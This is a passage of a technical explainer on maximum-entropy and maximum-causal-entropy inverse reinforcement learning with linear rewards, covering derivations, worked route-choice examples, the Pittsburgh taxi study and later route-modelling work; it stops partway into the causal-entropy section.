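# Maximum-entropy and maximum-causal-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with linear rewards: what the recovered weights mean and how reliable they are

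## What problem do these methods solve?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, that accounts for the recorded behaviour of a person or program, called the demonstrator. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. One widely used IRL method is maximum-entropy IRL (MaxEnt IRL), which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). An extension from 2010, maximum-causal-entropy IRL (MCE IRL), handles environments in which actions have random outcomes.

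The practical motive is that people can often do a task without being able to write down the trade-offs they make. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where a driver weighs speed against following distance, lane changes and the nearness of pedestrians. Both were competent drivers, yet they doubted that they could state the weights. Engineers in that position usually adjust a reward by hand until the machine behaves acceptably. The machine could instead copy the driver's actions directly, but this fails in unfamiliar situations. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a robot that has learned to turn right at a particular intersection. This doesn't help it choose a turn at an intersection the expert never visited, but a robot that has learned a preference for fast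 roads with few stop signs can still plan a route there.

### States, actions and trajectories

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on how the demonstrator got there. Ziebart and colleagues built such a process from the roads around Pittsburgh to model 25 taxi drivers. Its states are more than 300,000 road segments, and its actions are some 900,000 possible moves at intersections. They treated the transitions as deterministic, so a driver who turns left always ends up on the road to the left.

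A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of states and actions, such as a single taxi trip. Its probability is the product of the starting state's probability and, at each step, the policy's probability of the action taken and the transition probability to the next state. The horizon is the number of steps in the process, which may be infinite. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less when γ is below 1. Ziebart and colleagues' route model sums rewards without discounting, so γ = 1.

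A much smaller road map is enough to show the difficulties. A commuter driving from home to the office first crosses the river by a toll bridge (10 minutes, $3) or a free bridge (20 minutes). Each bridge ends at its own junction, and from either junction she can take the ring road (10 minutes) or drive through the city centre (20 minutes). The table shows the share of trips on each of the four routes under three policies she might follow.

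| Route | Minutes | Toll | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toll bridge, ring road | 20 | $3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Toll bridge, city centre | 30 | $3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Free bridge, ring road | 30 | $0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Free bridge, city centre | 40 | $0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

### Linear rewards and the matching guarantee

Without some restriction on the form of the reward there would be one unknown number for every state and action. The usual restriction is linearity. The analyst picks a list of features φ(s, a), measured quantities such as minutes and tolls, and supposes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

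r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + …

The analyst wants to learn the weights θ. For the taxi drivers, Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features, which count the miles driven on each category of road and the turns of each kind. The commuter example has two features, and both weights are presumably negative.

A feature total is the sum of one feature over a trajectory. The commuter's fastest route has feature totals of 20 minutes and $3. A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are the average feature totals of the trajectories it produces. Under policy A the average trip takes 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.4 × 30 = 27 minutes and costs 0.6 × $3 = $1.80. With real demonstrations the analyst doesn't know the policy, so they average over the recorded trips instead.

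Feature expectations matter because of a guarantee that Abbeel and Ng made the basis of their method. If two policies have equal feature expectations, they earn equal expected reward under every linear reward on those features. The proof takes one line, since the weights are constants and come out of the average:

E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ θ · φ(sₜ, aₜ)] = θ · E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)] = θ · μ(π)

With discounting, the feature totals include the same factors γᵗ. If μ(π) = μ(π′), the two policies have the same expected reward for every θ. If the two vectors of feature expectations are within a distance ε of each other and θ has length at most 1, the expected rewards differ by at most ε. Both results hold even if the demonstrator performs poorly.

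An imitator can perform as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward without learning what that reward is. Abbeel and Ng say explicitly that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. That may be enough for someone building a self-driving car, but it doesn't help a transport economist who wants to know how many dollars a commuter would pay to save a minute, because that number is a ratio of reward weights.

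The guarantee also covers only what the features measure. Policies A and B both average 27 minutes and $1.80, so they score the same under any weights on minutes and tolls. Suppose the commuter will lose her job if she often takes more than 35 minutes. Policy B takes longer than that on three trips in ten, while policy A never does. Lateness is not a weighted sum of minutes and tolls, so matching the averages does not control it. Abbeel and Ng show that when the true reward is not exactly linear, the loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest difference, in any state, between the true reward and a linear one.

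### Why perfect optimality leaves no unique answer

If we assume the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, many different rewards fit her behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, as does any constant reward in a process with a fixed number of steps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) adds constraints to exclude such empty solutions. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. More generally, Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the optimal policy stays the same under affine changes of the reward, which rescale it and add a constant. However, adding a constant is harmless only if every trajectory has the same number of steps. Where trips end on arrival, a constant penalty per road segment discourages routes made of many short segments. Ziebart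 and colleagues learned such a penalty for their taxi drivers, equivalent to 1.4 seconds per segment.

Even with these trivial cases set aside, the answer is not unique. Suppose the commuter takes the toll bridge and the ring road every day. This route is best for anyone who dislikes spending time and minds a dollar of toll no more than three and a third minutes of driving. She might not care about money at all, or she might count each dollar as three minutes. Watching her for longer would not show which is true, because she would take the same route either way. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this ambiguity degeneracy and treated it as a key issue in every version of the problem they studied. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, also note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does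 not identify the reward.

Assuming perfect optimality leaves too many possible rewards for a consistent driver and no useful one for an inconsistent driver, and real drivers are mostly inconsistent. For example, a commuter following policy A uses three different routes. If she is perfectly optimal, all three must be equally good. The first two differ only by ten minutes, so the weight on time must be zero. The first and third differ by ten minutes and $3, so the weight on money must also be zero. The only linear reward on these features that makes policy A optimal is therefore zero.

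Matching feature expectations does not determine behaviour. All three policies in the table average 27 minutes and $1.80, but they choose routes very differently. After the free bridge, a commuter following policy A always takes the ring road, while one following policy B takes it one time in four. Ziebart and colleagues objected to both ambiguities in the earlier work: many rewards fit one policy, and many policies, or mixtures of policies, fit one set of feature expectations.

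### Choosing by margin

The first methods for choosing among the answers looked for the reward that sets the demonstrator furthest apart from the alternatives. Ng and Russell picked the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other, suboptimal ones. Abbeel and Ng turned the idea into a loop. In each round their algorithm finds the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin. It then computes the optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the list. The loop stops when the margin falls below a tolerance, and a suitable mixture of the listed policies then comes close to the demonstrator's feature expectations. (The limit on length is essential, since doubling the weights would otherwise double the margin.)

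For the commuter who always takes the toll bridge and the ring road, maximising the margin over the other three routes gives a definite result, with all the weight on minutes and none on tolls. There is little reason to believe the zero weight on tolls, because it comes from the selection rule. She may well mind paying, but not enough to change her route.

When the demonstrator is inconsistent, the margin disappears. No weights make policy A better than all four routes, and Gammelli and colleagues point out that in such cases the optimisation can return zero weights and a zero margin. Maximum margin planning (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) allows violations of the margin but penalises them, and it demands larger margins over policies that differ more from the demonstrator's. Gammelli and colleagues credit this change with giving informative weights even when demonstrations are imperfect.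 Ziebart and colleagues, however, argued that the method still has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the rest, and they noted that it cannot give the probability of a demonstrated path. The second objection seems more fundamental, because describing a driver who takes several routes requires a model of how often she takes each, which a margin does not provide.

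### Entropy as the rule for choosing

Ziebart and colleagues moved the choice from rewards to probability distributions over trajectories, and they chose by entropy. The entropy of a distribution p is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes, the logarithm is the natural one, and outcomes with probability zero contribute nothing. Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and greatest when all are equally likely, which for four routes gives log 4 ≈ 1.386. For policy A the three routes in use contribute 0.361, 0.361 and 0.367, for a total of 1.089. Policy B has an entropy of 0.898 and policy C one of 1.284.

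The principle of maximum entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues credit to the physicist E. T. Jaynes (1957), is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the data. Here the data are the averages of 27 minutes and $1.80, and the principle selects policy C. The toll average fixes the share of trips over the toll bridge at 0.6. Given that, the time average fixes the share of trips on the ring road at 0.7. The averages do not link the second choice to the first, and neither does policy C, in which the commuter takes the ring road with probability 0.7 from either junction. Policies A and B each add a pattern that the averages do not require.

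*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives a second justification, based on a game. A forecaster assigns probabilities to the routes, and an opponent then picks the true distribution from those that match the averages. The forecaster's loss on each trip is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the route taken. If she forecasts policy A and the truth is policy B, her expected loss is infinite, because she gave probability zero to a route that occurs on 30% of trips. Her expected loss is also infinite if she forecasts B and the truth is A. If she forecasts policy C, her expected loss is 1.284 whichever matching distribution the opponent picks, and no other forecast has a lower worst-case expected loss. This is a good argument for caution in prediction, but it is not evidence that commuters actually behave like policy C.

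MaxEnt IRL maximizes the entropy of a distribution over trajectories. Gammelli and colleagues introduce it as a search for a distribution over reward functions, which is misleading because their own formulas are for a distribution over trajectories. Solving for this distribution introduces the weights θ. With deterministic transitions, each trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, which is the sum of θ · φ over its steps.

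A single set of averages now picks out a single distribution, but the rule does this by adding an assumption to the data. Suppose the analyst recorded ten trips in the proportions of policy A. The fitted model still puts 12% of trips on the slowest route, the free bridge and the city centre, which the commuter never took. What kind of noise does the method assume in a demonstrator's choices, and do real demonstrators err in that way? The answer affects what a weight means. A weight of −0.1 per minute might measure how much the commuter dislikes driving, how erratically she chooses, or both. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the fact that a whole set of rewards can still fit one policy under an entropy model. Ten trips are also a small sample. A hundred more would help the analyst estimate the averages of 27 minutes and $1.80 much better,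 but how much would they improve the weights, and would those weights settle on the commuter's real preferences?

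## How does the maximum-entropy method turn demonstrations into weights?

In MaxEnt IRL the weights come out of the entropy maximisation itself. Let f(τ) stand for the feature totals of a trajectory τ, and f̃ for their average over the recorded trajectories. When transitions are deterministic, the demonstrator's choices alone determine the trajectory, so the analyst can treat a whole route as a single choice. (Random transitions need a separate treatment, because the demonstrator does not choose how they turn out.) The method looks for the probabilities P(τ) that

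maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1,

where each sum runs over every trajectory the demonstrator could have taken.

### Deriving the formula

The standard way to solve such a problem is to add each constraint to the objective, multiplied by an unknown number called a Lagrange multiplier. There is one multiplier θₖ for each feature and another, λ, for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one:

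L = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + θ · (Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f̃) + λ(Σ P(τ) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each probability is zero:

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ · f(τ) + λ = 0

So log P(τ) equals θ · f(τ) plus λ − 1, which is the same for every trajectory. Taking exponentials, and choosing λ so that the probabilities sum to one, gives

P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(τ′)).

The sum Z(θ) is known as the partition function. It runs over all possible trajectories τ′ and turns the exponentials into probabilities.

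Ziebart and colleagues state this result without the intermediate steps. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) writes out the multipliers for a more general problem, which is to find the distribution closest to q(τ), the part of a trajectory's probability that comes from the environment rather than the demonstrator. With deterministic transitions and one starting state, q(τ) is 1 for every possible trajectory, and the problem reduces to the one above.

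Z can be infinite. On a map with loops, it includes routes that circle the same block any number of times, and Ziebart and colleagues note that the sum can diverge even when every road has a negative reward. Suppose a driver at some junction can circle either of two blocks, at a reward of −0.5 per circuit. There are 2ⁿ ways to make n circuits, each with an exponential of exp(−0.5n), so together they contribute (2 × 0.607)ⁿ ≈ 1.21ⁿ, which grows without limit as n increases. The formula works only for weights that penalize loops enough to keep Z finite.

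### Why the multipliers are reward weights

The derivation never mentions a reward. The multipliers earn the name of reward weights because f(τ) is a sum over steps, so that

θ · f(τ) = Σ θ · φ(sₜ, aₜ) = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ).

The exponent is the trajectory's total reward when the reward is r = θ · φ, and a route's features affect its probability only through that total. For any two routes Z cancels, and the logarithm of their odds is simply the difference in their rewards:

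log [P(τ₁) / P(τ₂)] = θ · f(τ₁) − θ · f(τ₂)

One more unit of reward multiplies the odds of a route by e, about 2.72, so weights are measured in log-odds per minute or per dollar. For the commuter, the maximum-entropy policy gives the ring road a probability of 0.7 and the city-centre route, which takes ten minutes longer, a probability of 0.3. The weight per minute is then −log(0.7/0.3)/10, or about −0.085. A similar calculation for the two bridges gives about −0.147 per dollar, and the ratio of the weights is 58 cents per minute. Whether a minute is worth that much to her depends on how she chooses, which the derivation does not specify.

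Because the weights are multipliers, they also measure how much each required average constrains the distribution. Raising the required average of feature k slightly would change the highest attainable entropy by −θₖ times the increase. For the commuter, one extra minute of average driving time would allow about 0.085 more entropy. A weight of zero means that the constraint on that feature has no effect, because the maximum-entropy distribution under the other constraints already has the required average.

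### The gradient

To find the weights, the analyst can maximise the average log-probability of the recorded trajectories,

ℓ(θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ).

The derivative of the first term is f̃. For the second,

∇ log Z(θ) = Σ f(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ) = Σ P(τ) f(τ),

which is the model's own feature expectation. The gradient is therefore the observed feature totals minus the expected ones:

∇ℓ(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

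The gradient of the log-likelihood ℓ is zero exactly when the model's expected feature totals match the demonstrators' average totals, so maximum likelihood and maximum entropy lead to the same weights. The feature-matching loss is −ℓ, which a computer minimises step by step. If the current model predicts more kilometres than the demonstrators drove on average, the next step lowers the weight on kilometres, which reduces the predicted distance. Snoswell and colleagues found that the algorithm published in 2008 computes the expected feature totals only approximately, and Ziebart's group confirmed this to them.

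The recorded trips enter the gradient only through f̃, so the commuter's policies A, B and C all lead to the same weights.

### A worked example with three routes

Suppose a driver can choose among three routes whose features are kilometres and tolls, and that both weights are −1.

| Route | Kilometres | Tolls | Total reward | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0.0183 | 0.212 |
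| B | 2 | 1 | −3 | 0.0498 | 0.576 |
| C | 1 | 3 | −4 | 0.0183 | 0.212 |

The exponentials add up to Z = 0.0864, and dividing each one by Z gives the probability of that route. Routes A and C are equally likely because they have the same total reward, even though they have nothing else in common.

Now reverse the problem. An analyst who does not know the weights sees 100 trips, of which 21 follow A, 58 follow B and 21 follow C. Comparing A with B, and C with B, gives two equations:

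2θ_km − θ_toll = log(21/58) = −1.016

−θ_km + 2θ_toll = log(21/58) = −1.016

The solution is θ_km = θ_toll ≈ −1.02. The weights differ slightly from −1 because 100 trips cannot split into 21.2, 57.6 and 21.2. In practice, chance would move the counts further from these values, by an amount that depends on the sample size.

Gradient ascent reaches the same weights. The observed averages are 2.21 kilometres and 1.21 tolls per trip. With both weights at zero, the model gives each route a probability of one third, and its averages are 2.33 kilometres and 1.33 tolls. Both components of the gradient are therefore −0.12, so both weights fall. At (−1, −1), the model's averages are 2.212 and 1.212, so both components are only −0.002 and the remaining steps are tiny.

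The weights can also predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet, which a table of past route shares cannot do. Removing the toll on route B would raise the route's total reward by 1.02, and the model predicts that its share would rise from 58% to 79%.

However, the good fit is not evidence for the model, because three routes have only two independent log-odds, and two weights can reproduce any pair of values. A split of 90, 5 and 5 would also fit exactly, with weights of 1.93 on kilometres and 0.96 on tolls, which would suggest that the driver likes both. With a fourth route, two weights would have to match three independent log-odds, and the model could fail to fit.

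### Label bias

A real map has too many routes to list, so a program has to work junction by junction. Let Z(s) be the sum of exp(total reward) over all routes from state s to the destination. MaxEnt IRL gives an action a that leads from s to s′ the probability exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′) / Z(s). Multiplying these probabilities along a route cancels every Z except the first and leaves exp(total reward) / Z(start), the formula derived above. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) set out this cancellation in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, their review of route and activity choice, and note that recursive logit, a model from transport research, uses the same recursion.

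In the action-based model that Ramachandran and Amir used for Bayesian IRL in 2007, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the reward of only the best route that begins with that action. Ziebart and colleagues objected to this with an example of three paths from A to B, all with the same reward. At A, the driver chooses between path 3 and a road that later forks into paths 1 and 2. The best route is equally good either way, so the action-based model gives path 3 a probability of 50% and paths 1 and 2 25% each. MaxEnt IRL gives each path a third. For the return trip from B to A, the action-based probabilities are different, although the roads are the same.

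This effect is called label bias, a term from research on labelling sequences of data. The action-based model compares a path only with the alternatives at each junction, so paths with many forks get less probability than their rewards justify. This can even make the worst path the most likely. Suppose paths 1 and 2 each have a reward of −1.0 and path 3 has a reward of −1.2. The action-based model gives a probability of 45% to path 3 and 27.5% to each of the others, while MaxEnt IRL gives 29% to path 3 and 35.5% to each of the others.

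Label bias also distorts weights. Suppose drivers use three equally good paths equally often, and two of those paths share a road until it forks. Two thirds of the drivers then take that road, and an analyst fitting the action-based model would conclude that the best route along it is better than the third path by log 2, or 0.69 units of reward. If the roads on that side had more lanes, the fitted weight on lanes would rise to account for the difference.

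But equal thirds are not always right. In *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019) consider almost the same example, except that two of the three equally good paths share most of their length and differ only in a last link that barely affects the total reward. They argue that a driver would hardly think of these two as separate routes, so probabilities close to 1/2 for the distinct path and 1/4 for each of the overlapping ones are more sensible. MaxEnt IRL cannot produce these probabilities because the odds between two paths depend only on the rewards of those two paths. Econometricians call this property independence from irrelevant alternatives, and Mai and colleagues note that many of them think it should be relaxed.

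To correct this, Mai and colleagues give each state s an additional parameter μ(s). When a road leads to a state with two equally good continuations, its value increases by μ(s) log 2. With μ = 1 this is MaxEnt IRL, and two thirds of the drivers take the road with the fork. As μ approaches zero, so does the bonus, and the split approaches 50/50. They report that their model recovered rewards and trajectories better than the standard models on taxi data and on an artificial grid.

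Which answer is right seems to depend on the roads. Two paths through different neighbourhoods are separate options, so a road that leads to both gives drivers more choice. But if a map records two parallel lanes of one street as separate links, MaxEnt IRL assigns the street a higher probability even though drivers have no additional route.

### The Pittsburgh taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Route choice was a good subject because drivers do not simply minimise travel time. Earlier research had found that only 35% of 2,517 routes taken by 102 drivers were the fastest according to a commercial route planner.

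Over 12 weeks, GPS devices in the Pittsburgh cabs recorded more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The researchers fitted the traces to the road network with a particle filter, which simulates many possible vehicles and concentrates on those that agree with the readings. They then split the traces into about 13,000 trips wherever a vehicle had stopped for long enough. This is difficult with taxis because letting out a passenger can look like waiting at a long red light. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, noisy or circular. They used 20% of the remaining trips for training and the other 80%, or 7,403 trips, for testing.

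The 22 features classify roads by type, speed and number of lanes, and classify turns as straight, left, right, hard left or hard right. Each destination creates a slightly different decision process, in which the trip ends on arrival. Ziebart and colleagues assumed the weights are the same for every destination and fitted one set for all 25 drivers. They restricted the model to reasonably good paths to save time and limit loops.

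The maximum-entropy model was compared with three others. The first predicts the fastest route, using typical speeds for each kind of road. The second is maximum margin planning. The third is the action-based model, which was scored both on its most likely path and on the lowest-cost path under its weights. All models were given the origin and destination of each test trip.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips matched to at least 90% | Average log-probability |
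|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

MaxEnt IRL was best on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the improvements are significant at the 1% level. But most of its gain over the fastest-route model came from learning weights at all. MaxEnt IRL matched 9.9 percentage points more trips than the fastest-route model, and the action-based model matched 7.6 points more despite its label bias. MaxEnt IRL's advantage over the action-based model is more impressive in log-probability, where the difference means that it gave a typical trip nearly three times the probability. (The paper calls these withheld trips in its table but training trips in its text.)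 None of the scores directly measures how accurate the weights are, since nobody knows the drivers' true weights.

In a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) asked what a navigation device could do with such a model. They reversed the split, using 80% of trips for training and 20% for testing, and added features for the time of day, the day of the week, traffic reports and each road segment. Because this gave the model so many weights, they penalised large ones to prevent overfitting.

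The first task was to predict a driver's next turn, given the destination, for 55,725 decisions at intersections. Random guessing was right 46.4% of the time. The best Markov model, which predicts the turn drivers took most often in similar circumstances, reached 86.2%. The MaxEnt model reached 91.0% without the time and traffic features and 93.2% with them.

In route prediction, the maximum-entropy model matched 82.6% of the distance overall, and at least 90% of the distance on 61.0% of trips. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.5% and 44.0% on the same two measures, and no Markov model did better than 62.5% and 30.1%. These figures are not comparable with the table above, because here the maximum-entropy model had more features and was trained on four times the share of trips.

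The third task was to guess the destination from the first part of a trip, and here the partition function is useful in itself. After a driver has gone from A to B, Bayes' rule gives

P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(destination) × Z(B → destination) / Z(A → destination).

The MaxEnt model gives a destination a higher probability if the drive from A to B has made it easier to reach. On 1,881 withheld trips, the average of its predicted destinations was 6.70 km from the true one after a tenth of the trip. The best version of Predestination, an existing system that assumes people take efficient routes across a grid, was off by 7.74 km at the same point. After 60% of the trip, Predestination was slightly more accurate, at 4.46 km against 4.70 km. The MaxEnt model's advantage was mainly early in the trip, when a traffic warning is most useful.

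### Route modelling since 2008

The taxi study was the largest IRL experiment its authors knew of. By 2023, Barnes and colleagues at Google were working with a road network of 200 million states and 110 million training trips. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, they compared several IRL methods in nine metropolitan areas and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. With a linear reward, MaxEnt IRL was correct on 45.21% of car trips and the action-based model on 45.24%. Predicting the fastest route was correct on 40.3%, and adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns raised that to 42.7%.

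Label bias made no visible difference to accuracy here. The action-based model assigned higher probability to the observed routes than MaxEnt IRL did, reversing the Pittsburgh result. The average negative log-probability, where lower is better, was 3.93 for the action-based model and 4.44 for MaxEnt IRL, and the order was the same for mopeds and scooters. With more complex rewards, the order varied. This weakens the case against action-based models as predictors of routes, but accuracy scores do not measure the separate problem of distorted weights.

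Barnes and colleagues also built a method between the two. It considers all routes for the first H steps and only the best route after that, so H = 1 is the action-based model and unlimited H is MaxEnt IRL. The most accurate setting they tried was H = 10, which also trained 70% faster than MaxEnt IRL. They suggest that people may weigh many options nearby and approximate the rest of the journey, but with a linear reward the gain in accuracy over MaxEnt IRL was only 0.3 percentage points.

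A richer reward improved accuracy more than any change of method. Their final model has 360 million parameters, including one for each road segment, and it raised worldwide accuracy for cars from 42.8% with the hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%. Some of those parameters have little to do with drivers' preferences. For example, the map wrongly marked a road in Nottingham as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment. The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on. Tran and colleagues warn that a platform helped select these routes, so they may not reveal what the population prefers.

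*A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022) keeps the maximum-entropy formula but replaces the linear reward with a neural network whose rewards depend on the context of the trip. Calculating Z exactly takes a lot of computation on a real road network, so Zhao and Liang estimated it from routes that a second, learned policy generates. Tran and colleagues report that Zhao and Liang's model could predict taxi routes in Shanghai to destinations that were missing from the training data.

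The most recent comparison is less favourable to the maximum-entropy family. In *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026) studied 131,792 trips in three districts of Seoul. They assume that each driver always takes the shortest path according to a personal, distorted perception of travel time. They measured overlap as the number of road links shared by the predicted and actual routes, divided by the number of links in either. Recursive logit, the closest relative of linear MaxEnt IRL in the study, scored 0.422. A neural IRL model based on Zhao and Liang's scored 0.445, path-size logit, which corrects for overlapping routes, scored 0.527, and the new model scored 0.666.

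These numbers do not show that exact minimisation describes drivers better than random choice does. The new model also had information on each driver's past driving style, the land use around both ends of the trip and current traffic, which recursive logit did not. Kim and colleagues also scored the two logit models differently. For recursive logit, they drew thirty routes and kept the one closest to the actual trip, whereas for path-size logit they averaged over ten candidate routes. The first procedure is generous, as they acknowledge, so recursive logit's low score is a real weakness in this test, but its comparison with path-size logit is much less clear.

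All of these studies test whether a model can predict routes under conditions like those in its training data. A transport planner needs to predict what happens when conditions change, such as the 21 percentage points that route B is predicted to gain without its toll. Tran and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and found only limited evidence on how well learned models predict responses to actual interventions or work on other road networks.

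## Why do random transitions call for causal entropy?

A driver who turns left at a junction knows which road comes next. A helicopter pilot in gusting wind can't be sure what an action will lead to, and neither can a mechanic who hasn't found the fault yet. They choose their actions, but chance partly determines the trajectory. MaxEnt IRL assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, so in these settings it has to separate the effects of the demonstrator's choices from the effects of chance.

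### The approximation of 2008

In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues imagined that chance decides in advance where every action in every state would lead. Given one such list of outcomes, o, the environment is deterministic, and each trajectory that agrees with the list has probability exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ, o). Averaging over the lists gives

P(τ) = Σ P(o) exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ, o),

where the sum runs over the lists that agree with τ. This sum is usually far too long to compute. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assumed that the randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every list. The result is a much simpler formula, which multiplies the exponential of the reward by the probability of each transition along the way:

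P(τ) ≈ [exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ)] × Π T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Gleave and Toyer show how this can fail, using an example that they simplified from Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). An agent can take a safe path, which always reaches a goal worth 1, or try a shortcut. The shortcut reaches the same goal half the time and otherwise ends in a disaster worth −100. Without discounting, the formula gives these probabilities:

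| Trajectory | Reward | Chance of the transition | Exponential × chance | Probability in the formula | Actual frequency if the agent tries the shortcut a third of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 1 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Shortcut, goal | 1 | 0.5 | 1.359 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Shortcut, disaster | −100 | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.167 |

According to the formula, the agent tries the shortcut a third of the time and almost always succeeds. An agent that actually tried the shortcut that often would meet disaster on one trip in six and earn −15.8 on average, while the formula implies an average of 1.

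The second assumption is false here, since Z is 2e if the shortcut will succeed and about e if it will fail. But even the exact average over lists is wrong. On the lists where the shortcut succeeds, both options are equally good and the agent takes each half the time. On the others, it takes the safe path. Overall, the agent tries the shortcut a quarter of the time and never fails, which would require knowing the outcome before choosing.

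Suppose a careful demonstrator tries the shortcut once in a hundred trips, and the only features are reaching the goal and meeting with disaster, with weights θ_g and θ_d. Under the 2008 formula, the odds of the shortcut against the safe path are 0.5 + 0.5 exp(θ_d − θ_g), which never fall below one half. The model therefore gives the shortcut a probability of at least one third however heavily the analyst penalises disaster, so no choice of weights can match the demonstrator's behaviour.

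Moving the transition probabilities into the exponent also shows the error. A transition with probability one half then has the same effect as subtracting log 2, or about 0.69, from the reward. A large enough reward always outweighs such a penalty, as Gleave and Toyer point out. If the shortcut succeeded only one time in a hundred but then earned 10, the penalty would be 4.6, and the formula would give the successful shortcut a probability of 98.8%, though no policy could make it succeed on more than 1% of trips. Gleave and Toyer add that with enough discounting the formula favours the original shortcut outright, because its reward comes a step earlier. With their rewards, this happens when γ is below 1 − log 2, or about 0.31.

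Snoswell and colleagues call the 2008 argument for random transitions heuristic and look for a rigorous one. The formula is the exact solution to their more general problem, in which the distribution stays as close as possible to the environment's part, q(τ). But that problem doesn't hold the transition probabilities at their true values, so the solution can match the averages by changing the agent's choices or how often the gamble succeeds.

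### Action entropy and transition entropy

A related difficulty arises if the analyst keeps the true transition probabilities but maximises the entropy of the whole trajectory. With a fixed starting state, that entropy has two parts:

H(trajectory) = Σ H(Aₜ | Sₜ) + Σ H(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ)

The first sum is the uncertainty of the demonstrator's actions, given the state. The second is the uncertainty of the transitions. On a road map the second sum is zero, so maximising the total is the same as maximising the first sum. When transitions are random, maximising the total favours actions with unpredictable results.

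Suppose two actions have the same reward, but one always leads to the same place, while the other leads to either of two equally good places with equal probability. If the demonstrator takes the second action with probability p, the total entropy is H(p) + p log 2, where H(p) is the entropy of the choice. This is greatest at p = 2/3, even though the rewards are equal. Real demonstrators might well take each action half the time, and the analyst would then conclude that they dislike the second one by 0.69 units of reward.

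This error differs from the one in the 2008 formula, which splits the two actions evenly in this case. Maximising total entropy attributes the environment's randomness to the demonstrator, whereas the 2008 formula treats her as able to control it. To avoid both errors, the analyst has to maximise the entropy of the actions alone and hold the transition probabilities fixed.

### Conditioning only on the past

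Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, did this with an idea from information theory, the causally conditioned probability. For a sequence of N actions and N states it is

P(A ‖ S) = Π P(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁).

The ordinary conditional probability P(A | S) would condition every action on all N states, including those that come after it. In the version with the double bar, each action depends only on what has already happened. The causal entropy is the expected value of −log P(A ‖ S), which is a sum over steps:

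H(A ‖ S) = Σ H(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

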